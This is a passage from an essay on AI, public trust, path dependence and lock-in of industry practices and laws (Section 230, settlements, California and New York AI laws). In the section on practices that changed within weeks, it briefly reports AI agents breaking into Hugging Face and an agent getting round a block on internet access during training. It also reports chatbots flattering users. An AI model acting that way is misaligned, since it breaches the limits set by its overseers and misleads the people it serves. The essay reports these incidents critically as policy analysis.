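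Tesla's lawyers tried something similar in 2023, in a lawsuit over the death of a driver using Autopilot. They argued that recordings of Elon Musk praising the system might be fakes, because he is a frequent target of them. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to answer questions about what he had said. A voter who sees a clip on a phone can't compel the speaker to answer questions about it.

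In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by claiming that real scandals are fake. The claim won back some support when people read about the scandal, but generally not when they saw it on video. The team ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before good AI video was common, so people may now dismiss video as easily as text.

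*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the liar's dividend from the chance that a recording is fake. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recordings are genuine and ten are fake. Without further evidence, the chance that a given recording is fake is 10 per cent, and a liar can exploit that doubt. Now suppose that cameras sign 80 of the genuine recordings in a way that forgers can't copy. Nobody can plausibly deny those, but ten of the 20 unsigned recordings are fake, so the doubt about each of them rises to 50 per cent.

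Signing therefore protects people with new cameras but hurts those without them. A witness who films a beating on an old phone would be less likely to be believed than before. Labels on AI content can backfire too. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labeled AI-generated as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them.

### Whether AI has already lowered trust

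Americans' trust in the news began falling long before chatbots. According to Gallup, 72 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media at least a fair amount in 1976. The figure was 45 per cent in 2018 and 34 per cent in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025 it had reached 28 per cent, a record low. Trust fell by 11 points in the four years before ChatGPT and by six in the three years after.

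Trust in news held steady in the years when AI text spread fastest. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, about 40 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey of almost 50 countries said they trust most news most of the time. Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023, then rose to 77 per cent in 2025. That share could still fall, because most people probably don't know how many papers AI has helped to write.

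None of this shows that AI has caused a general loss of trust, and politics and the pandemic explain more of the pattern. But experiments show that AI could cause one. Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real photographs. Those readers came to trust the news less, including the paper itself. They also visited its website more often over the following days, and months later fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. A careful source apparently became more valuable to them as fakes made reliable news harder to find.

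Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that the share of people in 17 countries who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while more people were using them.

### Two cases of recovery

Email went through a similar flood. Around 2009 nearly nine in ten emails were spam, and some people expected spam to make email useless. The security company Kaspersky still classed just under half of all email as spam in 2024, but most users see little of it. Spam filters improved because millions of people kept marking messages as junk, which gave mail companies constant, accurate corrections. Senders also began to prove their identity, which Google and Yahoo have required of bulk senders since 2024.

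Email recovered through permanent filtering, even though spam continued. The filters sometimes put genuine messages in the junk folder, and people who run small mail servers struggle to get their mail past the large companies' filters. AI text is a harder problem because people usually recognise spam at a glance, whereas a false sentence with a real footnote looks like a true one, and readers who don't notice an error can't report it. Search engines could still do for web pages much of what filters did for email, if they had good signals of quality.

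The American banking crisis of the 1930s shows that lost public trust can return quickly. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and people hoarded cash at home. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and let them reopen only after officials had judged them sound. William Silber (2009) calculates that people returned more than half of their hoarded cash within two weeks. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year.

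Depositors trusted the banks again because an outside authority could now keep a bad bank closed and the government would bear the loss if that authority made a mistake, not because they thought better of bankers. Slovic's students had responded to the same kind of power when they heard about the local board that could shut the plant. Nobody can inspect billions of web pages as examiners inspected banks, but the method might work for scientific journals, news organisations and AI developers. If a journal had to check every reference and lost its standing when it didn't, readers wouldn't need to spot invented citations themselves.

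Trust returns more slowly after deception. For 40 years the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them the truth. The press exposed the study in 1972. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) estimate that the news made older Black men avoid doctors and cut their life expectancy at 45 by up to a year and a half. Other researchers have questioned the size of the effect, but if the estimate is even partly right, men died early because they had good reason to distrust their doctors, and rebuilding trust later could not undo those deaths.

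## Industry practices and market positions set early

Journals and AI developers could accept outside checks like the ones that restored trust in American banks, but they would have to change their existing practices. Economists call this difficulty *path dependence*, the tendency of an early choice to persist because later choices build on it, even when a different choice would now be better.

### How an early choice becomes hard to leave

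The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the metal bars of his typewriter would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival machines without these bars soon offered more sensible layouts. But people who learned to touch-type learned on QWERTY. Offices then bought the machine that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, manufacturers were switching to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

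In David's account, the keyboard layout lasted because keyboards and typists had to match, each user gained when others chose the same layout (economists call this increasing returns), and anyone who switched lost the time they had spent learning it. Nobody could gain much by switching alone, so change would have required many people to switch together.

Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned the idea into a model, and Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version of it in small numbers. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A, and half prefer B. Someone who prefers B gets

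$$\text{A: } 8 + \frac{n_A}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 10 + \frac{n_B}{10}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters. For people who prefer A, the 8 and the 10 trade places.

At first everyone picks the technology they prefer, and the lead changes at random, like a series of coin tosses. Suppose 45 people have chosen A and 24 have chosen B. The next person prefers B but would get a benefit of 12.4 from it and 12.5 from A, so she chooses A. Everyone after her does the same, because A's lead keeps growing. Once either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone who follows chooses it. A lead of 21 appears after 441 adopters on average, and each technology is equally likely to gain it.

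Undoing lock-in gets more expensive with time. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would win back people who prefer B. When A leads by 60, the subsidy would have to exceed 4. Arthur (1983) points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, that small subsidies therefore fail after lock-in, while one large enough to work may drive out the leader instead.

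The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each previous adopter, and B at 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes A still better for the second, so no one ever chooses B. If 100 people had all chosen B, they would have received 1,885 in total instead of 1,495.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

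Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often make this mistake. In the last example, B's first 30 adopters would lose 93 in total compared with choosing A, and the next 70 would gain 483. A company that owned B could pay the early users to join and earn the money back later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that history shapes many choices, but they count an outcome as a market failure only if someone knew of a better alternative and could have brought it about at a worthwhile cost. They argue that nobody has proved such a case.

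The QWERTY keyboard probably isn't an example of a harmful standard locked in early. David cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments unreliable, and the studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, too little to justify retraining.

Britain's small coal wagons are a better candidate. Puffert cites Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation protected them, and a railway would have saved little until most had been replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War. Nobody has worked out whether changing the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the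 trouble, so the case may not pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

Under their test, a choice also doesn't count as a market failure if nobody could have foreseen its faults. That is reasonable for judging markets, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for learning by deployment, where a developer may find out from use that a practice is bad only after other people have come to rely on it. The four practices below differ in how far this has happened.

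### Training on work without consent

Well before AI became a large business, researchers were collecting images and text from the web without asking the people who made them. The ImageNet collection of labelled pictures appeared in 2009, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages in 2019. Few people objected when most of the results were academic papers. By late 2022 companies were selling image generators and chatbots that could compete with the people whose work they were trained on, and developers kept collecting.

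Nearly every large developer now depends on training with unlicensed text, as do the businesses that use their models. Future models could be trained differently. In 2025, researchers showed that models trained only on openly licensed text, from a collection called the Common Pile, could match Meta's small Llama models from 2023. This suggests that a developer could do without unlicensed text if it accepted weaker models, at least for a time. It could also pay for licenses. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. A hundred such deals would cost $6 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could afford but most new companies could not.

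It is also becoming harder for new AI companies to collect training data without consent. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within a year, site owners had told crawlers to stay away from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used training set. The companies that collected those pages earlier still have them. A strict consent rule would protect writers and artists from now on, but it would also protect those companies from new competitors unless they had to pay for the work they had already taken. In lawsuits over scraped work, courts are considering whether they must pay.

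### Publishing less about each new model

OpenAI published a paper on how GPT-2 worked even while it held back the full model. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety as the reasons. Other leading developers became more secretive.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have since measured this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The best scores in the 2023 edition were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

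| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers looked up public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led companies to publish facts they had never released. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes much of the 2024 improvement to this. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several became harder. They also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The average for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from about 55 to 49, while the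 overall average fell from 58 to 41.

Some companies did become less open. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained. AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The whole industry discloses little about training data, computing, how people use the models and what effects the models have.

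Secrecy about methods and training data looks more like a preference that companies could drop than a lock-in. Publishing methods helps rivals, and describing training data may help people who are suing the developer, but a company can start disclosing on its own by doing little more than writing a document. IBM scored 95 for transparency in 2025 and was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. Laws can also force disclosure. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that California has required public summaries of training data since January 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published theirs.

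### Chatbots that please people and speak as persons

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a therapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. The current practice of making chatbots that talk like people dates mainly from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI trained that model on conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, and then on human ratings of its answers. The model calls itself "I" and tends to agree with people.

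Many users now want chatbots that seem like people. After user protests brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Companion apps such as Replika depend on this appeal even more, because their product is a chatbot that seems like a person.

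In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers became less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on such ratings, or tracks which product people return to, will keep making its chatbot more agreeable.

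A developer can change a model's tone with a few written instructions, but users may then leave for a more flattering rival, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to change first. The style also spreads through training data, because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A friendly manner does many users no harm and helps some of them, but families have linked deaths to chatbots tuned this way. Fixes have mostly changed one company's product at a time.

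### Safety limits that companies write for themselves

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies.

Outside testers now look for the dangers that these policies list, and some lawmakers have written rules that require companies to publish a policy and follow it. A government that wanted to set the limits itself would need specialists, access to unreleased models and a view on how much danger is acceptable. Most governments have so far left that judgment to the companies.

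Individual promises are much easier to change than the system. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

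Anthropic might prefer that everyone pause, but it reasons that it would lose by pausing alone. An office considering a better keyboard in 1900 could have reasoned much the same way about switching alone. The argument isn't unreasonable, but the pledge to pause was meant for exactly the situation in which keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. People outside the company who had relied on the pledge had no say.

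### Practices that changed within weeks

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. That month Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a block on internet access. OpenAI then suspended other training and tool use for its most capable models, and within days Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

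On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments were still promises in early October, and their effect will depend largely on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

The need for coordination explains much of the difference between these changes and the four older practices. Either company could stop its own training or invite evaluators without others' agreement. Amodei's essay also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate worldwide, but Anthropic immediately committed only to the step it could take alone.

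The pauses were also easier because no customer had built anything on an unfinished training run. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users to protest, whereas protests from GPT-4o's users brought it back. OpenAI could resume whenever it chose, so the pauses demanded less of it than a permanent change would have, but they may also have little lasting effect. Anthropic paused six months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so the written pledge can't have caused its pause. The companies were responding to embarrassing incidents with identifiable victims, while regulators and the press watched. Harms that build up slowly, such as flattery, don't produce incidents like these.

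The same comparison suggests that a developer can still learn from a mistake and easily correct it if it notices before release, or while it is the only company following the practice. After customers and competitors have adopted the practice, the developer may understand the mistake just as clearly but can no longer correct it alone.

### Whether the leading companies are entrenched

A company's market position can become as hard to change as an industry practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. Few other companies can spend on this scale, and these four can also put some of their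 money into politics.

Customers depend on a few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models. In its survey earlier that year, only 11 per cent of businesses had changed supplier in the previous 12 months. Switching takes work because companies test and adjust their software to suit one model. The cloud services that models run on are even harder to leave. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch provider each year.

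The evidence against entrenchment is also strong. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in which company had the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. In Arthur's model, the leader stops changing after lock-in, so these changes are good evidence that no single developer has locked in the market. By Menlo's own figures, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from about half in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025. Dissatisfied customers can also switch to open models.

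Prices have also fallen sharply, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024 for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2025. This fall is harder to interpret, because low prices could reflect healthy competition or companies taking losses to win customers who will find it difficult to leave. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves proposed that a supplier could overcome a slow start by selling below cost to attract early users and raising the price later, and OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2024 while prices fell. Cheaper computing explains part of the fall in either case.

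Frequent changes in which AI company leads don't show that new companies can join the leaders. DeepSeek and xAI, both founded in 2023, have done so, but a new developer usually has to rent computing power, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI models. A business that switched from ChatGPT to Claude in 2025 moved from a developer that rented much of its computing power from Microsoft to one that rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

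## Settlements, laws and coalitions that fix early rules

Established companies can also influence the rules for their industry, and those rules can strengthen the companies that benefit from them. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) argues that a new law creates "spoils", and the people who receive them organise to keep and enlarge them. For example, after Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised and demanded better ones.

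People also plan on the assumption that a law will last. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have retired, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain towards private pensions because its earnings-related scheme had not yet matured.

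Laws can create opponents too. American regulations of the early 1970s covered many industries at once. This gave companies a common cause, and they formed or revived lobby groups representing business as a whole. Pierson warned that examples of feedback are easy to find but that researchers knew little about how often it happens. He suggested showing that a law is locked in by comparing it with a case where lock-in did not occur.

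### How Section 230 outlasted its first purpose

Two court decisions prompted the US Congress to pass Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, when the online industry was young and its future unclear. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an online service that did not check users' posts, was no more liable for them than a bookseller is for its books. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable because it moderated posts. Under these rulings, a service could protect itself by ignoring what its users posted.

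Two congressmen, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, thought this was backwards. Their provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and lets the service remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable.

Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted offensive adverts about the attack on the online service America Online, giving the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran sued the company for being too slow to remove the adverts after he complained. A bookseller who knows that a book is defamatory can be liable for selling it, but in 1997 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the adverts. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, argued that the court was wrong.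 Most other courts followed the ruling anyway, so judges created much of the immunity that companies later defended.

Copyright provides the kind of comparison Pierson asked for, because Section 230 does not cover it. In 1998 Congress protected online services from copyright claims over users' posts only if they removed infringing material when the owner complained. The same websites have worked under both rules ever since, so a duty to respond to other kinds of complaints would probably not have destroyed them. But copyright owners send many mistaken complaints, and websites would find it harder to recognize a defamatory post than a copied film.

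Congress last amended Section 230 in 2018, when it removed the protection for websites that knowingly help sex traffickers. Sex workers said the change made them less safe, because websites they had used to find and screen clients shut down. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used the criminal offence that the 2018 law created only once. In 2020 President Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

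At a Senate hearing in March 2026 for the law's 30th anniversary, senators showed little sign of agreeing on any change (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). Ted Cruz, who had once called for full repeal, now feared that repeal would make companies delete more speech to avoid lawsuits. Congress has also tried to add duties without amending the law. The Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, 2026). By August 2026 the two chambers were working on different versions.

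Companies have lobbied to keep their protection, as policy feedback would predict, but that only partly explains why the law has lasted. Many Republicans think websites delete too much, while many Democrats think they delete too little, so most changes would please only one side. Some of the law's defenders also don't profit from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says Wikipedia couldn't exist without the law. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, told the senators that the law was "not sacrosanct" but that she had yet to see a better one.

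Courts have narrowed the immunity more than Congress has. Law professor Jeff Kosseff found that judges granted it in most of the cases he reviewed from 2001 and 2002, but refused it in more than half of those from 2015 and 2016. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a teenager who had become addicted to social media. The companies plan to appeal. Correction took almost three decades, and children grew up using the products in the meantime.

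Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI developers. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the senators that an AI product generates its own output, while a website hosts other people's posts (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026)). Cox and Wyden agree, but the courts have not settled the question. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, call Section 230's immunity a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat with AI. Repeating it would require Congress to pass a new immunity for AI companies or courts to find one in existing law.

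### Two settlements without an appeal

A legal question can also stay open because the parties settle. In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits, including the one over Sewell Setzer's death. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not available.

Because of the settlements, no appeals court will use these cases to decide whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech, whether a chatbot is a product, or what a family must prove about the cause of a suicide. A ruling might also have shown whether a large company can hire a startup's founders without taking on responsibility for what they built. The suits raised that question about Google, which had rehired both of Character.AI's founders. Google said it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models, according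 to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*.

Other families can still cite the May 2025 decision that let the Setzer case go ahead, but it came from a trial judge and binds no other court. The settlement amount is not public, but the deal showed other families that such a claim can survive long enough to bring Google into negotiations. The suits against OpenAI raise many of the same questions and remain open. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI within days of the settlement.

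The legal scholar Marc Galanter described in 1974 how settlements can tilt the law towards organisations that go to court often. Suppose a company faces 50 similar suits for $10 million each, and the average family has a 40 per cent chance of winning. An appeal ruling for the first family would raise the chance in the other 49 suits to 70 per cent, and a ruling for the company would lower it to 20 per cent. If the first case has sympathetic facts and a 60 per cent chance of success, the company's expected loss from fighting it, in millions of dollars, is

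$$0.6 \times 10 + 49 \times 10 \times (0.6 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.2) = 6 + 49 = 55$$

The family can expect only $6 million from fighting, so both sides do better by settling for any amount between that and what the company expects to lose in court. In a weak case, where the family has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the company can expect to gain $47 million by fighting, because it will probably win a ruling that it can use in the other cases. As a result, appeals courts mostly hear the cases that companies want heard.

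Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Character.AI and Google reasoned like this. They may simply have wanted to avoid a public trial over a child's death. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, who represented all five families, had an interest in precedent. But he had to put his clients first, and a bereaved parent can reasonably prefer compensation now to years of appeals.

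The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic produced a public price when the company settled for $1.5 billion. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. Before settling, Anthropic faced a trial over the piracy that December, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

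The settlement covers about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per knowingly infringed work, so the payment is four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. It compensates for piracy and doesn't show what training costs. Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them, which costs far less than $3,000 a copy. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models.

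The fair use ruling came from one trial judge, William Alsup, and the settlement means no appeals court will review it, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) points out. An Anthropic lawyer therefore overstated its weight by saying that it "remains the law today". Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing books. Authors who opted out of the settlement are still suing Anthropic, and music publishers are seeking $3 billion from it. Developers keep training, so a ruling against them would cause more disruption each year.

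### Who gets to write the new laws

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. It would have let the state sue developers of the most expensive models if their lack of care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 he signed further AI bills that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed.

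A law that AI companies support may still protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish safety policies, so a law that makes rivals do the same requires little more of them. But SB 53's fines are small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's copyright settlement was 1,500 times the largest fine the law allows for one violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that cut the maximum to $1 million and brought the text closer to California's law. Illinois legislators have written their own bill, SB 315.

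Many AI companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with a national rule, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Schonander and MacCarthy describe a bipartisan House draft from 2026 under which a government centre would write voluntary standards for the most advanced models. Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) reports a stricter Senate draft from that September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

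Federal pre-emption could make an early mistake much harder to correct. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so for 30 years no state could test a different rule for users' posts and show the others how it worked. If Congress passed a weak AI law on the same terms, states could not make up for it with stronger laws. Companies can fairly reply that 50 different laws would burden small developers most. That burden has been limited so far because New York moved its law closer to California's.

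On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Seven companies had made voluntary promises to President Biden in 2023, and he then issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

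A voluntary accord is easy to abandon, but it could have a lasting effect if Congress treats it as a reason not to legislate. Section 230 also relied on companies to act voluntarily. Wyden has described it as a sword for removing harmful material and a shield against lawsuits, and has warned that companies could lose the shield if they don't use the sword.

### Campaign money

Companies and their investors are also spending on the elections that will decide who writes the next laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, with his wife. It favours a single national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and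 was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had set aside another $65 million for state elections.

That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson, who testified about Section 230, and a former Republican congressman lead the group. By these figures, the groups that want lighter rules had more than nine times as much money, but Public First Action has other donors and all the figures date from early in the campaign.

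The pattern resembles the business response to regulation in the 1970s, since state laws gave companies and investors a reason to organise. It also follows the recent example of cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic who lost his seat. The next Congress passed a digital currency law the industry wanted.

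Brown might have lost anyway, because Trump won Ohio by 11 points. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising changed almost no votes in American general elections. They found larger effects in some primaries, where voters can't choose by party, and Bores was running in a primary. Campaign spending may also influence legislators who are never targeted, by frightening them.

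### Whether early rules stay fixed

Some early AI rules have changed since 2024, which counts against a simple claim that such rules freeze. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and less than two years later an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. The amendment took effect six days before those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. American states pass new AI laws every year. The table lists some of the larger changes and who gained from them first.

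| Rule | What changed | Who gained first |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53 | Developers, though the public got new disclosures |
| New York's RAISE Act | Hochul cut the top fine for a first violation by 90 per cent | Developers |
| EU proposal to make it easier to sue over AI | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 | Companies facing claims |
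| EU duties for high-risk AI | The EU delayed them by 16 months, or 12 for AI built into regulated products | Companies that sell or use such systems |
| American law on intimate images, including AI fakes | Congress in 2025 made websites remove them within 48 hours of a complaint | People in the images |
| EU list of banned AI uses | The EU added tools that make sexual images without consent, from December 2026 | People in the images |

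Lawmakers mostly weakened or delayed general duties but quickly passed narrow rules against a harm with obvious victims. Six cases are too few to prove a trend, and some of the changes were sensible. For example, European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk AI, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how.

Policy feedback, in which a law gains defenders once people benefit from it, may explain part of the difference. Section 230 protected online services from the beginning, so they had reason to defend it almost at once. Nobody had yet benefited from the EU's high-risk duties when the EU postponed them. A job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027 will probably never learn that the law would have helped her under the original schedule. If this explanation is right, rules that shield companies become fixed sooner than rules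 that restrain them, especially when the restraints take effect long after they are passed.

Strict rules can become fixed too. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because the sonic boom disturbed people below. The rule limited speed, not noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quieter supersonic plane. Without one, there was little evidence that the ban had become unnecessary, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025. A premature ban on some use of AI could last in the same way, by preventing the experience that would show it was a mistake.

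Large companies may also come to defend a strict rule that small ones can't afford to follow, since a company that has already paid to comply has less reason to want the rule relaxed. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones being added. Some of the apps that left were probably intrusive or little used, but users also lost the apps that would otherwise have been made. There are few examples in AI so far, partly because governments have weakened or postponed the strictest rules before they took effect.

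Lawmakers can make rules easier to update. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and the European Commission can adjust the amount of computing that brings a model under the AI Act's strictest rules without passing a new law. Legislators can also set expiry dates. One on Section 230 would have forced Congress to vote on the law again. But legislators can keep extending a temporary law. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, to help a young industry, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

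## When learning by deployment is worth an irreversible loss

An expiry date lets legislators reconsider a law after seeing how it works. Economists have studied how much the chance to reconsider is worth and when it justifies delaying an irreversible step. Their models also apply to releasing an AI system and show how much a lasting loss weakens the case for learning by deployment.

### What waiting is worth

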